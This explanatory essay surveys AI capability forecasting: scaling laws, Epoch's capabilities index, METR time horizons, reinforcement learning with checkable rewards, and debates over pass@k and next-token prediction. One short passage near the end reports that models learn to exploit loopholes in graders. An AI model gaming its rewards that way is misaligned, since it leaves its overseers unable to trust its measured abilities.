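They also tried forecasting scores through loss, in two stages. The first stage used compute to forecast the probability a model gives to the correct answers, and the second used that probability to forecast the score. The probability accounted for over 95% of the variation in scores, but the two-stage forecasts still missed by 6% to 7% of the score on average, compared with 2% for the direct formula. Small errors in the first stage grew in the second, where the curve relating probability to score is steep.

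In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied problems where the model has to write out a solution. They tested Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. Their score was the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

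Forecasts based on compute were reliable only if the largest model used to fit them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The team then replaced compute with the probability that a model gives to a correct written solution. The constants of that law stayed stable even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, though its forecasts were about as accurate overall as those based on compute. This probability is a kind of prediction loss measured only on the text that matters, so routine tokens don't swamp the important ones.

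With one attempt per GSM8K problem, their fitted law has an irreducible term of about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise these models' success rate above e⁻², or about 14%. With around 100 attempts, the term vanishes. The larger models trained by Krajewski and colleagues, on a mix that was one-tenth worked mathematics, solved more than half of GSM8K. The 14% limit was specific to Pythia and its training text, so it would have been a bad guide to what next-token prediction can achieve.

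### Why the studies disagree

Lourie, Hu and Cho counted every task in the data they re-analysed, including those on which the models hardly improved. Krajewski and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks, used a single training recipe, and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. When they trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, scores rose more than 10 points above chance on only eight of the twelve benchmarks. Scores for code and mathematics stayed at chance.

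The forecasts also differ in how far they extrapolate. A factor of 6.7 is a little over one year of growth in training compute at the recent rate. Most reasonable formulas will agree over that distance near the middle of an S-shaped curve. Krajewski and colleagues say that reliable forecasts begin only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. A lab that keeps its data and method fixed can probably forecast a familiar benchmark one model ahead. The evidence gives much less support to forecasts for a new skill, a different data mix or a model a thousand times larger.

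### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark also covers too short a stretch of progress to show whether ability has slowed down. One that is hard enough for today's models would have given GPT-4 a score near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. It builds on the method that Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which comes from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. The basic formula is

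expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose b is 140 and a is 0.2. A model with an ability of 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 88% and one at 160 would score 98%. The steps in ability are equal, but the last adds only 10 points because a model scoring 88% has only 12 left to gain.

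A program estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the benchmarks together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if results from other models link their tests. The unit is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that having no outside unit lets Epoch combine many kinds of test but makes the result harder to interpret.

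### Whether ability gains slowed

Gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up after April 2024. Epoch AI tracked the best score to date across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted two connected straight lines to it. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 90% faster. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Only 17 of the models set a record, and Epoch did not compare its two lines with a smooth exponential curve.

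The April 2024 date for the break is odd because it is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch's 90% interval for the date also ends before that release. This is probably because the two fitted lines had to meet, which ruled out a sudden jump. If ability did jump in September 2024, the lines would fit best with the steeper one starting earlier.

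In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was nearly 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. This suggests that scores both jumped and began to rise faster in September 2024, two months before the press began to report that scaling had stalled.

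Those reports of a slowdown were reasonable for anyone judging by ordinary models. Between March 2023 and May 2024, OpenAI's best ECI score rose by only 2.6 points, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. OpenAI's published losses can be compared with Epoch's scores for five OpenAI models.

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.7 |
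| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 147.1 |

From GPT-4o to o1, the ECI rose by 14 points at the same loss, mainly because of reinforcement learning. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, it rose by 9 points, about a year and a half of progress at the older pace, as the loss fell by 0.028. The second comparison is the better test of what prediction adds because neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, though some of the gain may come from nine months of better post-training. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two months after GPT-4.5, scored 137.5 on the ECI.

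Epoch AI's April 2026 report also found the acceleration on three of the four metrics it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models again fitted all three best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves fitted each metric nearly as well.

The exception was WeirdML V2, the five-attempt coding test, where a single straight line fitted best. This may be because companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at that setting. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

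### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, proposed a measure in more familiar units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits the curve

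ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are constants for that model. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. If β were 0.6, GPT-5 would succeed 65% of the time on tasks half that long and 35% on tasks twice that long.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The horizon also leaves out a lot of variation between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

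The horizon has been doubling faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figure of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. Those two points alone would give a doubling time of about four months, so the 3.6-month figure is best treated as approximate.

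METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become nearly too easy for the models it tested. In January 2026, METR (2026) had already enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more had risen from 14 to 31. Within weeks it measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Ajeya Cotra had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus result, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts were much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November was close to her original forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

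### How far to trust the horizon trend

People's times on the tasks are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of tasks it used an expert's figure because it had no valid measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

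Some doublings of the time horizon may also take more improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated each task's difficulty for AI separately from the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

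METR's older measurements put GPT-4's time horizon at about 5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at about 30 minutes in October 2024. Almost all of that progress falls in the range where doubling the time horizon takes a smaller gain in ability. Each doubling since then has required a larger gain, yet doublings have come faster. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the usual chart overstates progress in 2023 and 2024 and understates the acceleration that followed.

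### One acceleration per company

An industry record can also mislead because it tracks only the company in the lead. Ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record came from OpenAI, so the break in the record line largely reflects OpenAI's models.

Epoch's scores allow a rough check of nostalgebraist's view that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up each company's progress once, at different times. The next table lists each company's best ECI score at the start of three different months.

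| Company | April 2024 | October 2025 | August 2026 | Points a year to October 2025 | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 161.7 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Anthropic | 126.5 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 13.6 | 18.7 |

OpenAI's best score in April 2024 was still the original GPT-4's, unchanged for a year. Since then it has risen by about 16 points a year, without speeding up. Anthropic's gains sped up only after October 2025. This is the pattern nostalgebraist describes, but the evidence for Anthropic is thin. Its speed-up here is only about 1.4 times, near the bottom of METR's range for the company, and the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score alone means the rate could be anywhere from 15 to 23 points a year.

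If nostalgebraist is right, each company has moved once from a slower rate of progress to a faster one, but the combined record could look like continued acceleration. The next increase in the rate would then need another new method. From the first reasoning models to August 2026, the ECI record fits a constant rate reasonably well. By mid-August, no scored model had beaten Fable 5's June result, so the record was about 2 points below the trend line, still within the range Epoch's fit allows.

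### What the scales can and can't measure

Gregory Lewis objects to all such charts. In *General capability* (2026), he argues that deciding whether progress is exponential or slowing requires a scale on which each added unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI ability has this property. The ECI has risen almost linearly since late 2024, but someone could just as well report e^(ECI/10), which would quadruple every year. Both versions rank the models in the same order, and the test results don't show which has the right units.

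Lewis's objection is strong against claims about the shape of a curve over several years, but weaker against claims of a sudden change. If a line becomes twice as steep at one date, any smooth relabelling of the scale leaves it twice as steep just after that date as just before, and a jump remains a jump. The objection therefore defeats the claim that ability has been growing "exponentially" since 2022, but the break around September 2024 can withstand it.

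A harder problem is that the three metrics that sped up in Epoch's April report draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch warns that other work may not have accelerated as much. For its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but no series of such results is yet long enough to show whether the pace changed in 2024.

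## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

OpenAI's o1 could solve many problems that GPT-4o could not, although the two had the same prediction loss. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also taught o1 to write long reasoning before it answered.

### How a model learns from checkable problems

Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, divides training into pretraining on web text, a middle stage on better text and worked solutions, and reinforcement learning. By the last stage, the model can write something that looks like a solution to a maths problem, and it is sometimes right. One step of reinforcement learning then goes roughly like this:

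1. The training program gives the model a problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes several attempts, say eight. It picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. A checker gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program subtracts the average score of the eight attempts from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Researchers call the result the advantage.
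5. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in the others less likely.

This method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. For every attempt, the program tries to increase

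advantage × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

where p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gave to the T tokens it wrote. Pretraining increases the same sum of logarithms, but for text that somebody else wrote, and with a weight of 1 in place of the advantage.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will succeed at least once in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds sometimes. This fits the evidence from open-source projects, cited in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining compute.

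The checker grades only the final answer, so the training procedure doesn't specify how the model should reason. But some attempts will include rechecking the arithmetic or starting over when an approach fails. If those attempts are right more often, the tokens that begin a recheck become more likely, and the model gradually writes longer solutions. The model can also use the intermediate results it has written as input for later steps, and theorists have proved that this expands what a model can compute.

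DeepSeek showed the effect most clearly with R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without worked examples. R1-Zero's success rate on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% before this training to 71.0% after it, according to DeepSeek's January 2025 report. The typical answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek used R1-Zero to seed a longer process. According to Lambert, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on selected good solutions and finished with more reinforcement learning.

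### The same loss with very different ability

Kaplan paired OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI to show how much of this improvement does not show up in the loss. 机器之心 reports these scores, which are close to Epoch's.

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
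| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss are 22 points apart, and the model with the lowest loss comes third. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Claude 3.7 was the first of them that could reason at length before answering, but the 2.9-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 must have come from other changes after pretraining.

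According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. A good predictor is already useful after light post-training, and nobody can tell from its loss how much more reinforcement learning would add. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models.

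A version of GPT-4.5 with o3's training might have beaten both GPT-4.5 and o3, but OpenAI never released one, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 more post-training because this stage is hard to scale up. It takes a lot of testing, which costs more on a large new model, and it needs high-quality practice data that people take time to design and collect. OpenAI had little time because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding.

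DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek has said which ones share a base. Epoch AI gives V3, a conventional chatbot, a score of 133.1 on the ordinary ECI, and R1, built on the same base a month later, a score of 139.7. At the pace of models without reasoning, that 6.6-point gain would take about 13 months. By Lambert's figures, R1's reinforcement learning used only about 5% as many GPU-hours as the pretraining, although that leaves out failed experiments and the work of making the data.

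Two months after R1, DeepSeek improved V3's post-training, borrowing techniques from R1, and V3 reached 137.1 while still answering without long reasoning. So a good part of what R1 gained from reinforcement learning seems to have carried over to shorter answers. The two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 give a rough idea of how much long reasoning itself adds. The version that reasons first scored 144.8, and the version that answers directly scored 139.0.

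### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

A few pairs of models can't show how much of the general trend comes from outside pretraining. Ivanov estimated this for open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that outsiders can measure the loss of the base model themselves. He found 19 with a known base model and an ECI score. They had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and their makers released them between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted

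ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here a, b and c are constants, and c is the yearly gain among models with equally good base predictors. The estimate of c is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at a fixed loss improved about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (35% to 75%).

If half the progress continues at a fixed loss, a complete stop in pretraining gains would roughly halve the pace. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. One reason for doubt is that makers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed ones, so some of the 6.9 points may reflect pretraining progress at another company. The estimate also comes from a period when both pretraining and post-training were improving, and post-training might yield less after several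 years on the same base model.

OpenAI's loss curve covers only code, but Ivanov's measurements suggest models that predict code well usually predict other text well too, at least among the 19 he tested. He measured loss on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ends. The three rankings of the models were very similar, and the choice of text hardly changed the 52%.

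### Why the ECI didn't jump when OpenAI's loss fell

If lower loss raises ability, the steep fall in OpenAI's loss from early 2026 should have shown up in its models' scores. METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Neither index limits output length, so models with this skill score higher on both.

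Suppose, using invented numbers, that before 2026 lower loss added 2 points a year to OpenAI's scores and better use of long outputs added 12. If these contributions then changed to 9 and 5 points, the total would still be 14 points a year, and the index would not show the change.

This explanation requires a coincidence, since one source of progress has to weaken just as the other strengthens. That is less of a coincidence if both depend on the same staff and computers, because a company that moves them from reinforcement learning to pretraining speeds up gains from pretraining at the expense of gains from reinforcement learning. METR could test the explanation by scoring old and new models with a strict limit on output length. If it is right, those scores should start rising faster in early 2026. METR published the explanation as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.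 A simpler possibility is that the fall in loss came mostly from tokens that matter little for the benchmarks.

### Whether reinforcement learning levels off

Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different curve from the power law of pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs and fitted the success rate on held-out problems with

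R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

If B equals 1, a model that starts at 30% and approaches 60% reaches 33% with a tenth of C_mid, 45% at C_mid, 57% with ten times C_mid and 59.7% with a hundred times. The gains from each tenfold increase would look steady to someone who watched only the middle of the run, and almost exhausted to someone who watched only the end.

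The runs levelled off well below 100%, at a limit, A, that depended on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger models, longer reasoning and bigger batches also raised it, while several other design choices changed only how quickly a run approached its limit. Some methods that looked better in short runs had a lower limit, so a lab that relied on short runs to choose a method could pick one that does worse in long runs.

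The team then chose a good combination of settings and trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. The results are good evidence that a single reinforcement learning run has a ceiling and that changing the model or the settings moves it. The experiments mostly covered mathematics, so they don't show what the curve looks like for the long programming tasks companies now train on.

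### How much further gains cost

Toby Ord is more worried about how much compute it takes to climb such a curve. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. Using about 100 times more compute to answer raised the model's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more answering compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

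Ord then compared this with pretraining. Earlier studies had found that a hundredfold increase in training compute improved performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in the compute used to answer. By the same two-to-one exchange rate, matching that gain through reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase in its compute. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is about the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, so on this estimate reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to achieve another such step.

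The millionfold figure is uncertain because it combines only a few slopes, and the main ones come from one model on one competition, where scores can't exceed 100%. The slope of an S-shaped curve also depends on where a run falls along it. Khatri and colleagues also found that a better method can shift the whole curve.

Ord's point about timing is stronger. Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale while companies spent very little on it, and Lambert's figures show how fast this has changed.

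| Model | Date | Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | about 5% |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | October 2026 | more than 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November 2026 | about 400% (estimate) |

Ten times more reinforcement learning would have multiplied the total GPU-hours for training by about 1.4 for a model like R1, but would multiply them almost sevenfold for one like Beam. GPU-hours somewhat exaggerate the growth of reinforcement learning, because chips spend much of this stage generating attempts and do less arithmetic per hour. Still, the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining can't repeat its rise from 5% to 170% without an enormous increase in spending. Lambert also cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic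 and OpenAI's combined compute, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

Reinforcement learning compute can probably grow only about as fast as a company's total compute from now on. If Ord is right, the gains in ability it contributes should then slow. The ECI record had not clearly slowed by August 2026, but better pretraining may have compensated for any slowdown from reinforcement learning, which is the kind of offset METR's note describes.

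Practice environments, like compute, could run short. Lambert estimates that current training uses around a million of them, each with tasks and a way to grade them. If a grader has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a single badly designed reward can do real damage under heavy optimisation, and Anthropic runs thousands of these environments.

### Whether companies are just buying longer answers

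Longer reasoning also costs more money every time someone uses the model. In another 2025 essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared models at different output lengths and concluded that most of the first reasoning models' improvement came from longer outputs. If every further gain required a longer and more expensive answer, progress would stop when answers cost more than they were worth.

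*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a reply published by Redwood Research, looks at costs on METR's tasks. One reader suggested checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of task they can complete.

A model's cost should be compared with the human price for the same task, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Suppose a model completes a one-hour task for $5 when a professional would charge $100, and a later model completes an eight-hour task for $40 when the professional would charge $800. The model's cost has risen eightfold, but it is still a twentieth of the human price. Progress would be unsustainable in Ord's sense only if that fraction kept rising.

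Small models are another reason to doubt that longer answers explain most of the recent trend. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series, scored 146.3 on the ECI in March 2026. That is within the margin of error of o3's 147.1, the record eleven months earlier. Longer answers can't easily explain this, since o3 already wrote long reasoning and was much more expensive. Ord's claim fits the first jump to reasoning models in 2024 better than the two years that followed.

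### Does it create ability or draw it out?

One question is whether reinforcement learning enables a model to solve problems that the base model could not solve, or only makes it succeed more often on problems that the base model already solved occasionally.

To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

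pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance on each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three. With one attempt, its average rises from 5% to 56%. With a hundred attempts, the base model would score 99% and the trained one only 70%. The trained model is far more useful and yet solves fewer different problems.

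Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt or a few. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually solved more, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The base version of one 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to most of the trained models' solutions.

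In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must have had the ability already. They mostly failed to improve other families of models, so findings from Qwen, which many of these experiments used, may not apply to models in general.

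### Objections to the pass@k evidence

A correct answer may be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if another model also judged the reasoning correct. On that measure, a model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts they tried. But guessing can't explain everything Yue and colleagues found, because they read some of the base models' solutions and found valid ones, and they also used programming tests, which a model can't pass by guessing a number.

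Another objection concerns the length of training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and code. On some puzzles, the original model failed on every attempt, while the trained model almost always succeeded. Pass@k rose most where the original model had been weakest. Where it was already strong, especially in mathematics, pass@k sometimes stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had reported. The original model had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so the study did not test a pure base model.

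Experiments with artificial tasks help to explain both results. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combine two of them. The model could then combine more than two, which it had not practised. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) controlled exactly what data their models were pretrained on. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do with 128 attempts only when the practice problems were difficult but occasionally solvable, and when pretraining had included at least a little relevant material.

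This is what one would expect from a method that learns nothing when every attempt fails. If a problem needs four skills and the base model gets each right 5% of the time, it solves the whole problem about six times in a million, and training directly on such problems would make no progress. But the model solves problems that need only the first skill 5% of the time, which is enough to learn from. Once that skill is reliable, the model solves problems that need the first two skills 5% of the time, and the same process can continue until it learns all four.

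Whether the final ability was "already there" then depends on how many attempts one allows. The base model would almost certainly fail within 1,024 attempts, so the ability would count as new, but it would succeed within ten million. With unlimited attempts the question becomes meaningless, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, including a correct proof of any provable statement. A solution that turns up once in a million tries is also useless without a reliable checker to pick it out.

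The short training runs that Yue and colleagues examined seem mostly to have brought out abilities the base models already had. Longer training on well-graded problems can go further, though it always starts from things the base model sometimes does. Beam's developers ran more than 100 million attempts, which allows for many steps beyond that starting point. Outsiders can't run pass@k on the leading companies' base models, so nobody has published the comparison for the models where it would matter most.

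### What "next-token prediction alone" can mean

If "scaling next-token prediction" means only pretraining, no leading model fits the description, and the boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning has blurred. Companies now include written reasoning in the later part of next-token training, some of it generated by models trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks it is unclear whether a true base model, with hardly any reasoning ability of this kind, still exists. Reinforcement learning pipelines also include next-token prediction. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 to predict the next token of solutions the company had selected, a step that differed from ordinary next-token training only in how the text was chosen.

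That selection uses a checker to add information about what is correct, whereas pretraining rewards a model for reproducing whatever an author wrote, including the errors. The argument that a model can never do better than the people it imitates may therefore hold for pretraining but not for o3. An argument against producing text one token at a time applies to both, because reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of tokens but the model still generates them one at a time.

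## Whether predicting one token at a time sets a ceiling

A model that writes one token at a time can in principle produce any text that another method could. The probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore write entire proofs or novels with the same probabilities as the source it learned from. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this argument but point out that training may never produce such a predictor. A real predictor also makes mistakes and has limited computation for each token. The technical arguments for a ceiling start from these shortcomings.

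### Compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model feeds its own output back in as input, so an early mistake becomes part of what it works from. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake, all n tokens are right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, the chance is 37% for 100 tokens, 13% for 200 and 0.004% for 1,000.

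The formula puts no lower limit on e. A model has an even chance of producing 1,000 tokens without a mistake if e is about 0.07%, and 100,000 tokens if e is about 0.0007%. The formula implies a ceiling only if e can't fall that low and any mistake is fatal.

Existing models make it hard to believe that every mistaken token ruins an answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 71% of AIME problems with answers that typically ran to thousands of tokens. If an answer had 5,000 tokens and any mistake ruined it, R1-Zero could have made only about one mistake per 15,000 tokens. An error rate that low seems unlikely, because its reasoning was muddled and mixed languages. Many of its tokens were probably poor but didn't stop it from reaching the right answer.

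Most texts can continue in several acceptable ways, so the error rate e should count only the tokens that spoil the result. Correcting mistakes lowers e further. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of its tokens but later fixes 99% of those mistakes. Lasting mistakes then affect 0.01% of tokens, and the chance of a 1,000-token text without any rises from 0.004% to 90%. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a separate program could check each step and make the model backtrack when it finds a mistake.

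The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

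The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and graded only the new addition at turn 100, so inherited errors did not count. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model got the new addition wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but also got worse after a faulty one. The researchers suspect that this comes from learning to predict likely continuations, since a record full of mistakes will probably contain more.

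Ordinary models therefore do worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. But this effect disappeared in the reasoning versions of Qwen3, whose accuracy at turn 100 was no lower when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over likely continuations. It may also be because these models work out each turn afresh, without access to their earlier reasoning. Deleting the earlier history helped the ordinary models too, which favours the second explanation.

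Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek V3 could add no more than six when it had to answer immediately, while R1, built on the same base model, could add more than 100. GPT-5's result implies at most about one lasting mistake per 10,000 additions. The test scored only the final total, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 made very few mistakes or corrected them along the way. Either would counter LeCun's argument, and the 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November 2026 would be hard to explain without at least one of them.

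### When training teaches a shortcut

In his argument, LeCun assumes that training produces a predictor with a small error rate. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that ordinary training fails to do this on a simple task they call the path-star graph.

Several arms run outwards from one starting point, and every point has a number as its label. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the start and the far end of one arm. The model has to write out the path between them. Suppose the links are

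9→40, 3→15, 62→28, 3→71, 15→62, 71→9

and the path must lead from 3 to 40. The answer is 3, 71, 9, 40. The only hard part is choosing 71 over 15 for the first step, and a model can do this by tracing back from 40 to 9 and from 9 to 71.

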